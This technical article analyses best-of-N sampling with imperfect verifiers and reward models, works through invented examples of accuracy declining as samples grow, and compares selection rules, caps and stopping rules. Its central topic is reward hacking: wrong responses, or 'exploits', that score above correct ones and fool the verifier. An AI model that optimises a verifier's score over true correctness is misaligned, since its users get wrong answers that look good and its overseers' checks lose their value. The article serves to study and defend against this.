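# Selection rules that keep accuracy from falling when an imperfect verifier chooses among many samples

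## How a verifier picks one answer out of many samples, and how it can be fooled

A large language model writes text by randomly drawing each next word from a range of likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. A common way to take advantage of this is to ask many times and keep one response. The person asking usually doesn't know the right answer, so a second model often makes the choice by scoring every response. The simplest such procedure, best-of-N, draws N responses to one question and returns the one with the highest score.

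The model that writes the responses is the generator, and the model that scores them is the verifier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on about 7,500 school math problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. A generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a single model of 175 billion parameters that answered once.

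Some verifiers estimate human preference rather than correctness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained one on human judgements of which of two summaries was better, and ran best-of-N with up to 2,048 summaries of the same post. Verifiers of this kind are usually called reward models. Best-of-N works the same way with any verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as a three-line algorithm: draw N responses independently, score each with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

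Drawing more samples helps because coverage, the probability that at least one of the N responses is correct, never falls as N grows. If each response is correct with probability 0.30, ten independent responses are all wrong with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. But the user receives only one response, so the verifier has to pick a correct one. In the experiments of *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage rose above 95% with more samples, while three methods of picking an answer, including best-of-N with a reward model, stopped improving at around 100 samples.

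Accuracy, the share of questions on which the selected answer is correct, can also fall as N grows past some point. This fall is called the accuracy decline. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then dropped, which they attributed to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A verifier scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors may roughly cancel when averaged over a large batch, but not when the verifier picks the highest-scoring response. That response scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the verifier overrated it, and a larger batch offers more chances of a large overestimate.

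*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a simple case in which a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a response with a given score is then that score multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A larger N raises the top score and widens the gap between score and expected quality, but expected quality still rises. This kind of noise makes extra samples less useful than their scores suggest, but it cannot by itself explain why accuracy would fall.

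For that to happen, higher scores must stop indicating higher quality at the top of the range. Gao and colleagues expect this mainly with responses unlike those in the verifier's training data. For example, they suggest that if longer answers were always better in training, the verifier may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give the same account of best-of-N in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They say the scores are a fair guide to quality on typical responses, but as N grows, selection shifts towards atypical responses whose high scores come from formatting or other surface patterns.

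Such weaknesses are easy to find. Stiennon and colleagues had their verifiers compare two summaries of a post, one being its title and the other the same title written twice. The larger of two verifiers preferred the doubled title in about 42% of pairs, and the smaller one in about 15%. Cobbe and colleagues found that even a verifier much smaller than its generator worked well, and suspected that it often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

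An exploit is a wrong response that the verifier scores above correct ones. Exploits can arise without intent, because the generator samples at random and some samples happen to trigger a weakness in the verifier.

Responses that pass an imperfect verifier are most likely to be wrong on hard questions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers a verifier that only passes or rejects. If a sample is correct with probability α, the verifier passes wrong responses at a rate ε, and a share ρ of all samples passes, then the probability that a passing response is wrong is (1 − α)ε/ρ. For example, suppose that ε = 0.01 and every correct response passes. About 9% of passing responses are wrong if one sample in ten passes, and about half are wrong if one in fifty passes. When human experts rechecked passing responses for the same paper, they found more wrong ones among questions that had needed more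 attempts.

### Four kinds of sample

One invented question is enough to follow the decline by hand. The generator produces four kinds of sample, with these probabilities and scores:

| Kind of sample | Probability | Verifier score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.80 | the right one |
| Common wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | the same wrong one each time |
| Scattered wrong answers | 0.29 | 0.20 | a different one each time |
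| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.95 | another wrong one, the same each time |

This verifier is very good by ordinary standards. It scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one in 69 cases out of 70, or 98.6%.

Best-of-N returns a correct response if the N samples include no exploit and at least one correct response. A single sample is something other than an exploit with probability 0.99, so all N samples are with probability 0.99^N. From this one has to subtract the cases with no exploit and no correct response either. In those cases every sample is a common or a scattered wrong answer, which has probability 0.40 + 0.29 = 0.69 for one sample and 0.69^N for all of them. Hence

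accuracy of best-of-N = 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | At least one correct sample | At least one exploit | Average score of the returned response | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 4% | 0.71 | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 0.80 | 88% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 28% | 0.84 | 72% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.90 | 37% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 92% | 0.94 | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 10 because an eleventh sample is more likely to replace a correct choice with an exploit than to replace a wrong choice with a correct one. It corrects a wrong choice if the first ten samples contain neither a correct response nor an exploit and the eleventh is correct, which has probability 0.30 × 0.69^10, or 0.73%. It replaces a correct choice if best-of-10 would have returned a correct response and the eleventh is an exploit, which has probability 0.01 × 0.88, or 0.88%. With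 each further sample, the first probability shrinks by almost a third, while the second shrinks far more slowly.

The verifier is the same in every row of the table, and it ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time. Exploits make up one sample in a hundred at every N, but best-of-N returns an exploit if even one appears among the samples, which becomes more likely as N grows.

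The average score of the returned response rises with each row of the table, so someone who monitored only the scores would conclude that the system was still improving at N = 256. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher score from the imperfect measure goes with a strictly lower true reward. In the example, that regime begins at the eleventh sample.

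*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a general formula for where the curve ends up. It sorts scores into ordered bins and proves that, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to the share of correct responses in the highest bin that any response reaches. In the example, that bin holds only exploits, so accuracy tends to zero. Accuracy would still tend to zero if exploits were one sample in a million, but it would take a much larger N. If 95% of the responses in the top bin were correct, accuracy would tend to 95%. A figure such as 98.6%, which averages over all responses, is therefore of very little use for predicting the accuracy of best-of-N with many samples, because best-of-N would never return almost all of the responses in that average.

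Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, so an exploit with a score of 0.81 would give the same accuracies as one with 0.95. The size of the scores matters for rules that add them up or turn them into probabilities.

The example is easier than real benchmarks in one respect, because real questions differ in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The example is also harder than real benchmarks in that some real questions may have no exploit that the generator would ever write, so average accuracy over many questions need not fall to zero as it does on this single question.

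### Scoring a response and counting an answer

A verifier scores each response independently of the others. In the example, the exploit scores 0.95 whether it is the only sample or one of 256. The other samples provide further information through answer agreement, which is the number of the N responses that end in the same final answer.

Agreement among samples can select an answer without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 worked solutions per question and returned the most common final answer. On the school problems of Cobbe and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on different correct solutions reaching the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

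In the example, the scattered wrong answers fit that idea, but the common wrong answer does not. About 40 in every 100 samples end in the common wrong answer and about 30 in the correct one, so a plain count becomes more likely to return the wrong one as N grows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which repeated samples from a generator with a systematic bias reinforce the false conclusion. It also shows up in practice. On MATH, Iyengar found that the accuracy of majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

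On this question, when N is large, choosing by score alone selects the exploit, which has the highest score but makes up only one in a hundred samples. Choosing by frequency alone selects the common wrong answer, which has the most samples but half the score of a correct one. The correct answer ranks second on both measures, so a rule that combines score and frequency could select it.

Counting works only when one can tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy in mathematics or multiple choice, where a program can compare numbers or letters. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and note that open text would need some measure of whether two responses agree. In the *PoTRE* (2026) experiments, exact matching was enough for tasks with structured outputs, but free-form financial reasoning required another language model to read the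 candidates and pick out the most common answer, which adds a component that can make mistakes. An essay or a summary has no final answer to compare, and two good summaries of the same post may not share a sentence. For tasks like these, the scores of single responses are often the only information a selection rule can use.

The simplest remedy for the accuracy decline is to limit the number of samples. In the theoretical model of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the best number is three or fewer, even if sampling used no compute. Weighted majority voting adds up the verifier scores of all responses that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. An agreement filter discards answers that too few samples support before the verifier chooses. Soft best-of-N, one of the methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025),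 picks a response at random, favoring higher scores, so an exploit is not returned every time it appears. Penalties, such as the one Yu and colleagues subtract from each score, lower the ranking of responses that are unusual for the generator. Using several verifiers can help if a response that exploits one does not exploit the others, although Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

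## How to test whether a selection rule stops the decline

A useful test measures how accurate a selection rule is, as well as whether its accuracy falls as N grows. A rule that ignores the verifier and always returns the first response has the same accuracy at every N. On the question with four kinds of sample, that accuracy would be 30%, while best-of-10 is right 88% of the time.

### The procedure

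1. Collect questions with known answers and split them at random into a calibration set, for choosing settings, and a test set, for measuring accuracy.
2. Draw one large pool of responses to each question.
3. Score every response in the pool once with the verifier, and mark it correct or incorrect using the known answer.
4. On the calibration set, choose the settings of every rule, including the N at which best-of-N is most accurate.
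5. On the test set, for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the largest affordable N, draw many random subsets of N responses from each question's pool. Apply every rule to the same subsets.
6. For each rule and each N, compute the share of subsets in which the rule returns a correct answer, first for each question and then averaged over questions.

Generating and scoring the responses takes the most compute, but it happens only once. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 responses per question and took all their subsamples from these. *Large Language Monkeys* averages over 100 subsets at each N. Sometimes the responses already exist. Iyengar ran every experiment on published responses, including 10,000 for each of 128 MATH problems.

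Best-of-N can be tested without random subsets. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how to sort the pool by verifier score and count the subsets in which each response ranks highest. The third-ranked response, for example, is selected from every subset that contains it and neither of the two above it. If no two responses have the same score, these counts give the exact average over all possible subsets. A vote depends on all N responses, so it still needs random subsets.

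At N = 1 every rule has only one response to return, so all the curves should start at the same point. If they don't, there is probably a bug.

The calibration and test sets can differ a good deal in difficulty. Iyengar split the tasks in half at random up to ten times, and on a set of programming problems the halves differed by 3 to 8 points in true success. This matters little for choosing a cap, which only requires ranking the values of N correctly, but an accuracy from the calibration set should never be compared with one from the test set.

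### What to compare a rule with

Four baselines are needed, and each catches a different mistake.

Comparing a rule's accuracy with that of a single response shows whether sampling more was worthwhile. Huang and colleagues tested a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues. With the smallest of four verifiers, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response. Their own rule prevented this loss, but its 0.9% gain over a single response was no larger than the 0.9% margin of error, so a single response would have done about as well.

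Plain majority vote shows how much agreement achieves without a verifier. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) drew 500 responses to each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Best-of-N was right on 83.6% of the problems. An agreement filter with a very low threshold raised this to 86.0%, but plain majority vote did slightly better, at 86.4%. Stricter thresholds brought the filter to between 86.6% and 87.4%.

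The most important baseline is best-of-N at its tuned cap, the N that worked best on the calibration set, because limiting N is the remedy that takes the least compute. A more elaborate rule that needs a much larger N just to match this baseline uses more compute for no gain.

No rule that picks from the N responses can be more accurate than coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct response among the N. Better selection could therefore recover only the gap between a rule's accuracy and coverage. The remaining errors come from the generator.

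Rules can differ only on questions whose samples include both correct and wrong responses. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on these mixed questions alone. GSM8K had 472 of them with 32 samples per question. The paper also separates the questions on which correct responses are in the minority, where a plain vote tends to fail. Scoring only mixed questions makes differences between rules easier to see, but the results are not comparable with accuracy on all questions. More questions become mixed as the number of samples, N, grows, so a curve over several values of N needs a fixed set of questions, chosen using the whole pool of samples.

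### Three verdicts

A selection rule can change the decline in three ways. It may only delay the peak, so that accuracy still falls, but from a larger N. Accuracy may instead rise and then stay level up to the largest N tested. Or it may level off above the accuracy of best-of-N at its tuned cap.

The following invented results, in percent of questions answered correctly, include one rule of each type.

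| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50 | 71 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| Majority vote | 50 | 58 | 64 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Best-of-N | 50 | 66 | **74** | 70 | 61 | 52 |
| Rule A: delayed peak | 50 | 63 | 71 | 75 | 69 | 60 |
| Rule B: plateau | 50 | 62 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Rule C: plateau above the cap | 50 | 65 | 74 | 78 | 79 | 79 |

Best-of-16 is right on 74% of the questions, while rule B is right on 70% with 64 times as many samples. A comparison only at N = 1,024 would miss this, because rule B is 18 points more accurate than best-of-N there, and its curve never falls. Rule B would still be useful to someone who has no labelled questions for finding the cap, if its own settings work without tuning. Rule A is slightly more accurate than the tuned cap at N = 64 but needs a cap of its own, and only rule C gives a reason to draw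 more samples.

A plateau in accuracy is established only for the values of N tested. Suppose a rule removed 99 of every 100 exploits from the question with four kinds of sample, leaving one exploit in every 10,000 samples. Accuracy would peak at 99.7% near N = 22 and still be 97.5% at N = 256, which would look flat on a typical test set. But at N = 10,000 it would be 37%. The rule would only move the peak to a larger N, so a report of a plateau should include the largest N tested.

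If the accuracy of best-of-N is still rising at the largest N that is practical, no special rule is needed to stop it from falling. With the largest of their four verifiers, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-8,192 improved Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 13.1%, compared with 12.4% for their own rule, a difference well within the margin of error. This needs to be checked again when the generator changes. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model and found that the larger one's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often with 16 of 19 verifiers.

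### Noise

Many rules differ by only a point or two, so it matters how much of the difference is chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. If two rules were tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the rules would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

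Testing both rules on the same questions makes much smaller differences detectable, because a hard question is hard for both. The difference in accuracy depends only on the questions that one rule gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose rule A is right on 400 of 500 questions and rule B on 410. Both are right on 396, only A is right on 4, and only B is right on 14. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 0.84 points by Miller's paired formula. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so B is probably better. The unpaired formula would give an interval from about −3 to 7 points, which includes zero and so would not show which rule is better.

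Averaging over many subsets reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the answer noise, but in comparisons between pairs of models on MATH-500, that noise was typically more than twice as large as the question noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

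Averaging over subsets does not add new questions, however. Drawing 100 subsets for each of 500 questions gives 50,000 results, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 points, which is far too small. Miller recommends averaging within each question first, then computing the standard error from the 500 averages. Another option is the paired bootstrap in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which draws whole problems at random with replacement, keeps all results for each one, and recomputes the difference 10,000 times.

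Choosing the best N on the test set overstates peak accuracy. Suppose true accuracy is 80% at each of ten values of N. If each value were tested on its own 500 questions, the highest of the ten measurements would average about 82.8% by chance. Using the same questions for every N correlates the errors, which reduces the excess to about 1.4 points if the correlation is 0.75. That is still as large as many reported improvements.

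Yu and colleagues report peaks of this kind, taking the highest accuracy over all N from 1 to 512. On GSM8K, best-of-N peaked at 79.3%, and their penalty rule scored 81.1% at N = 512. This bias works against their rule, because only the 79.3% is a maximum. A bigger concern is their 95% interval of ±0.1 points for the 81.1%, which is based on three repeats of the sampling. They would have needed roughly 590,000 questions to get an interval that narrow if it also covered the choice of questions.

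Subsets nearly as large as the pool are not independent draws, since most of them contain the same top-scoring responses. Hosseini and colleagues estimated best-of-64 from pools of 128. By their formula, the top-scoring response is selected in half of all subsets of that size, and one of the top four is selected in 94%. On the question with four kinds of sample, a pool of 128 with no exploit would give a measured accuracy of nearly 100% at N = 64, and a pool with one exploit would give 50%. Drawing more subsets from the same pool would not bring either estimate closer to the true figure of 53%. When N equals the pool size, there is only one subset, so the spread between subsets is zero even though the result is no less uncertain.

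Random variation in individual pools partly averages out over many questions, and a bootstrap over whole questions accounts for the rest. It still helps to make the pool several times larger than the largest N. Even the 20,000 responses used by Huang and colleagues are only about 2.4 times their largest N.

### What "scaling-monotonic" promises

A few rules have been proved scaling-monotonic, including the agreement filter of Di and colleagues and a rule by Huang and colleagues that keeps its choices close to the generator's usual responses. The term sounds like a guarantee that accuracy never falls as N grows. Huang and colleagues introduced the term, and Di and colleagues formally defined it.

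Regret is the true quality of the best possible response minus the expected true quality of what the rule returns. If responses are either right or wrong and the rule returns a single response, regret is the probability that this response is wrong. Verifier error is the root-mean-square difference between the verifier's score and true quality over the generator's responses. A rule is scaling-monotonic if, for any target δ > 0, there are a verifier error ε₀ and a sample count N₀ such that regret is below δ whenever verifier error is at most ε₀ and N is at least N₀. The question, the number of answers the rule may submit, and the generator's chance of producing the right answer all stay fixed.

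Best-of-N's accuracy can tend to zero as N grows even when verifier error is small and only one sample in a million is an exploit. If the verifier scores correct responses 0.999, exploits 1 and all other wrong responses 0, its error is only about 0.001, and rarer exploits would make it smaller. But best-of-N picks an exploit whenever the samples include one, and this becomes almost certain as N grows.

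Scaling monotonicity, as Di and colleagues define it, allows accuracy to fall as N grows, although they write that it "guarantees that the performance of the algorithm does not degrade when increasing N". With δ = 0.10, accuracy could fall from 97% at N = 32 to 91% at N = 1,024 and still meet the condition, because regret stays below 0.10 throughout. The definition also does not restrict accuracy for N below N₀. A real verifier's error is fixed and may be larger than the ε₀ that a useful δ requires. In their experiment on competition math problems, with N from 100 to 2,000, Di and colleagues report only that the filter's accuracy did not fall significantly.

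Huang and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy for their rule. They note that accuracy may fall as the number of samples N grows if it starts above this minimum, but it will not drop below it. The minimum can be modest. Yu and colleagues report that the rule's accuracy did not fall with N, but for most generators and verifiers it struggled to outperform best-of-N at a well-chosen N.

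## Limiting the number of samples

A limit on the number of samples keeps best-of-N from reaching the point where more samples lower its accuracy, which comes after N = 10 on the question with four kinds of sample. The limit can be a single number fixed in advance for all questions, or the sampler can check a stopping rule after each sample to determine whether to draw another. All of these rules save compute, but only some make best-of-N less likely to select an exploit.

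### Finding the cap from percentiles

HedgeTune, an algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looks for the tuned cap by solving an equation instead of trying many values of N. It needs a set of responses, each with a verifier score and a true reward. The true reward measures how well a response meets the real goal, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the correct answers are unknown, the paper suggests getting true rewards from a language model acting as judge, or from a stronger verifier that takes too much compute to run every time.

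For best-of-N, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect the responses with their scores and true rewards.
2. Replace each score with its percentile u, the share of responses to the same question that score no higher.
3. Work out how often best-of-N returns each percentile. All N samples fall below u with probability u^N, so the returned percentile has density N·u^(N−1).
4. Treat N as a continuous number and compute the gain, the rate at which average true reward changes as N grows. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the gain is the integral of r(u)·u^(N−1)·(1 + N ln u) over u from 0 to 1.
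5. Search for the N at which the gain is zero, using a standard root-finding method, and round it to a whole number.

On the shared question, the scattered wrong answers occupy percentiles 0 to 0.29, the common wrong answer 0.29 to 0.69, the correct responses 0.69 to 0.99, and the exploits 0.99 to 1. True reward is 1 between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere. Step 3 gives an accuracy of 0.99^N − 0.69^N, which matches the formula derived by hand.

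The factor 1 + N ln u in step 4 is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/N) and positive above it. At N = 10 the boundary is 0.905, so a slightly larger N moves probability from percentiles below 0.905 to percentiles above it. This shifts some probability from wrong answers to correct ones and some from correct answers to exploits. The gain and loss in correct answers are equal when 0.99^N·ln 0.99 = 0.69^N·ln 0.69, which gives N = 9.996, or 10 after rounding.

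The paper calls this point the hacking threshold. It formally defines the threshold as the largest parameter value beyond which all larger values give a lower average true reward, even though the verifier's score keeps rising. Read literally, this definition does not identify the peak. On the shared question, N = 10 meets the condition, but so does every larger value, because accuracy keeps falling. The paper evidently means the smallest such value, since HedgeTune searches for the peak.

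A smoother case shows how the best cap depends on the size of the verifier's blind spot. Suppose true reward equals the percentile u up to some point c and is zero above it. The verifier then ranks responses perfectly except at the very top, where everything is worthless. The average true reward of best-of-N is

N/(N + 1) × c^(N+1).

As N grows, the first factor rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0. The average reward peaks when N(N + 1) = −1/ln c, which for c = 0.99 gives N ≈ 9.5. Drawing 9 or 10 samples gives exactly the same average reward, 0.814. At N = 100 the average is 0.36, lower than the 0.49 of a single response. If the worthless region shrinks from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the best N only roughly triples, to about 31.

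### Why the curve can turn more than once

HedgeTune stops at a point where the gain is zero, which is safe only if there is just one such point. Theorem 1 of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* is supposed to guarantee this. It covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, and selection rules with one parameter that steadily shifts probability towards higher-scored responses as it grows. According to the theorem, average true reward under these conditions either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The paper lists best-of-N as a qualifying rule. Its conference slides repeat the claim informally for any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose high-scoring responses as its parameter grows.

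The claim is false for best-of-N. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of the verifier's score and again above the 0.999 quantile, and 0 elsewhere. This reward is bounded and never negative, and its average under best-of-N is 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | 1 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

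The curve peaks near N = 3, reaches its lowest point near N = 45 and then climbs to almost 1. A verifier would produce this curve if it overrated a large group of wrong responses but gave its highest scores to a rare kind of response that is always right. Slightly smoothing the sharp edges of the reward would barely change the averages.

The error is in the last step of the proof. The proof multiplies true reward by 1/N + ln u, which gives a function that changes sign once as u increases. It then applies a theorem of Karlin's that averaging a function over a suitable family of distributions cannot add sign changes. The theorem requires the function to stay fixed as N varies, but this function depends on N and changes sign at e^(−1/N), which moves towards 1 as N grows. In the counterexample, this point passes through the band between 0.9 and 0.999, where reward is zero, and the gain changes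 sign a second time.

Karlin's theorem supports a weaker claim about best-of-N. If true reward only rises and then falls as the percentile u increases, the accuracy curve has at most one peak. Subtracting any constant from the true reward leaves a function that changes sign at most twice in u, so its average changes sign at most twice in N, and in the same order if it changes twice. The accuracy curve therefore can't fall below a level and later rise above it again. The shared question meets the condition because its correct responses form one unbroken block of percentiles. A real verifier may not, and checking requires the same labelled responses as measuring the curve directly.

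The paper also offers a shortcut for predicting the curve's shape from the slope of true reward at the bottom and top percentiles. Opposite slopes indicate a peak or a trough, and two zero slopes indicate no turning point. This fails on the shared question, where true reward is flat at both ends but accuracy climbs from 30% to 88% and then falls towards zero.

The search could fail on the counterexample in several ways. Bisection cannot start, because it needs opposite signs at the two ends of its range and the gain is positive at both N = 1 and N = 5,000. Newton's method started at N = 40 converges to the trough at 45. The formal definition of the hacking threshold gives no answer, because no value of N is better than all larger ones, even though accuracy drops from 61% to 5% before recovering.

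It is safer to measure accuracy over the whole usable range of N and choose the N with the highest accuracy. Doubling N at each step is usually fine enough. On the shared question, every N from 8 to 13 is within about a point of the peak, and doubling would lead to choosing 8, at 87%. Sorting each question's pool by score, as Hosseini and colleagues do, gives the whole curve from existing responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* falls back on an ordinary search over settings when true rewards are unavailable and there are only pairwise preferences between responses.

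HedgeTune and a direct sweep both depend mostly on the few calibration responses that the verifier scores highest. Best-of-N returns a response from the top 1/N by verifier score almost two thirds of the time. With 100 calibration responses to a question, the top 1/50 contains two, so the estimate for that question at N = 50 depends mostly on those two.

### Drawing N at random

A cap on best-of-N has to be a whole number, and the step from one sample to two is already large. Best-of-Poisson, also from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replaces the fixed number with a random one. For each question, it draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-N with that many. The average number of samples is μ + 1, which can be any number above one.

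Best-of-Poisson was designed to keep the selected responses close to the generator's usual distribution. For any given average verifier score, one distribution of selected responses departs least from the generator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Sampling directly from this ideal distribution is not feasible for a language model, but when scores are spread evenly, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score with a divergence at most 0.007 higher. Reinforcement learning on a reward model aims at the same trade-off, so Best-of-Poisson approximates its result without any training.

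Randomising N cannot raise accuracy above that of the best single N, because the accuracy of Best-of-Poisson is an average of best-of-N accuracies over different values of N. On the shared question, its accuracy is 0.99·e^(−0.01μ) − 0.69·e^(−0.31μ). This peaks at 86.5%, when the average number of samples is about 11, while the fixed cap of 10 reaches 88.0%. With an average of 100 samples, Best-of-Poisson falls to 37%, the same as best-of-100.

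### Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

With a fixed cap, the generator draws as many samples for a question it almost always gets right as for one it rarely gets right. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the decision to continue sampling as a case of the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. In that problem, a person faces closed boxes with random prizes, pays to open each one, and may stop at any time and keep the best prize found. Here each box is a response, the prize is its verifier score, and the price of opening the box is the cost of generating the response.

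When all boxes are alike, the best strategy is to sample until a score reaches a fixed threshold τ, called the fair-cap value. This threshold satisfies E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c, where v is the score of the next response and c is the cost of a sample in the same units as the scores. While the best score so far is below τ, another sample raises it by more than c on average.

On the shared question, the rule's accuracy changes abruptly with c, the score deducted per sample. With c = 0.01, the equation is 0.30(0.80 − τ) + 0.01(0.95 − τ) = 0.01, which gives τ ≈ 0.77. The rule stops at the first correct response or exploit, after 3.2 samples on average, and the result is correct 97% of the time. With c = 0.001, τ rises to 0.85, which only exploits exceed. The rule then samples past every correct response until an exploit arrives, after 100 samples on average, and is always wrong. Lowering c below 0.0015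 causes this failure, because the rule optimizes the verifier's score and exploits score highest.

The solution assumes that the distribution of scores is known. When it isn't, as is usual, Kalayci and colleagues estimate τ from the scores seen so far and add a safety margin. Their rule stops when the best score exceeds this upper estimate, so it tends to sample a little too long while it has little data. For exponentially distributed scores with mean m, the fair-cap value is m·ln(m/c), and the rule replaces m with an inflated average of the observed scores. The margin in their proof is very cautious. With a 10% allowance for error, it stays at its maximum of 50% until about the 354th sample. In practice, they tune the confidence level.

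They also found that the median score differs widely between prompts, even with the same verifier, so a single cost or threshold would not mean the same thing for every prompt. To correct for this, they use the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores as a benchmark and convert every score into the probability that the response would be preferred to that benchmark.

The resulting rule matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations on average on AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, two public collections of requests to AI assistants. This saves compute, but the target is still the verifier's score, so a bad response that the verifier scores highly ends the search just as a good one does.

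### Stopping at the first score above a threshold

The shared question with c = 0.01 shows that a score threshold can protect against exploits if correct responses can reach it. The threshold rule draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose score exceeds a threshold t, or the highest-scoring one if none does within N samples. It does not need a price or a model of the scores.

With t = 0.75, only correct responses and exploits pass. Correct responses are 30 times as common as exploits, so the first response to pass is correct with probability 0.30/0.31, or 97%. Allowing more samples does not change this probability because the rule stops at the first response that passes, whereas best-of-N would keep sampling after finding a correct response.

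| Accuracy on the shared question | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% |
| First score above 0.30 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| First score above 0.75 | 30% | 75% | 94% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| First score above 0.90 | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% |

With a threshold of 0.75, accuracy plateaus 9 points above best-of-N's accuracy at its best cap, and the rule uses about 3 samples on average instead of 10. With a threshold of 0.30, accuracy plateaus at a low level because the common wrong answer also passes. A threshold of 0.90 accepts only exploits, and if none turns up, the rule returns the highest-scoring response. It therefore always returns the same response as best-of-N, and its accuracy falls in the same way.

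Accuracy plateaus at the share of correct responses among those that score above t, so the rule is easier to calibrate than best-of-N at large N. On the shared question, 31 of every 100 calibration responses score above 0.75 and help estimate that share, whereas the accuracy of best-of-256 depends on the top few responses in a thousand.

The share can be low, however. If correct responses were one in 1,000 instead of 30 in 100, and exploits stayed at one in 100, the first response above 0.75 would be correct only 9% of the time. Stopping early cannot solve the problem when exploits outnumber correct responses, though best-of-N would do no better. Scores also vary between prompts. If correct responses to another question score 0.70, a threshold of 0.75 admits only exploits, and the rule behaves like best-of-N again. Setting the threshold as a percentile of the question's own scores avoids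 this, but estimating the percentile takes some samples.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

A stopping rule can use answer agreement instead of scores. The simplest version stops sampling when the leading answer is k votes ahead of the next, so it takes a few samples on easy questions and more on contested ones.

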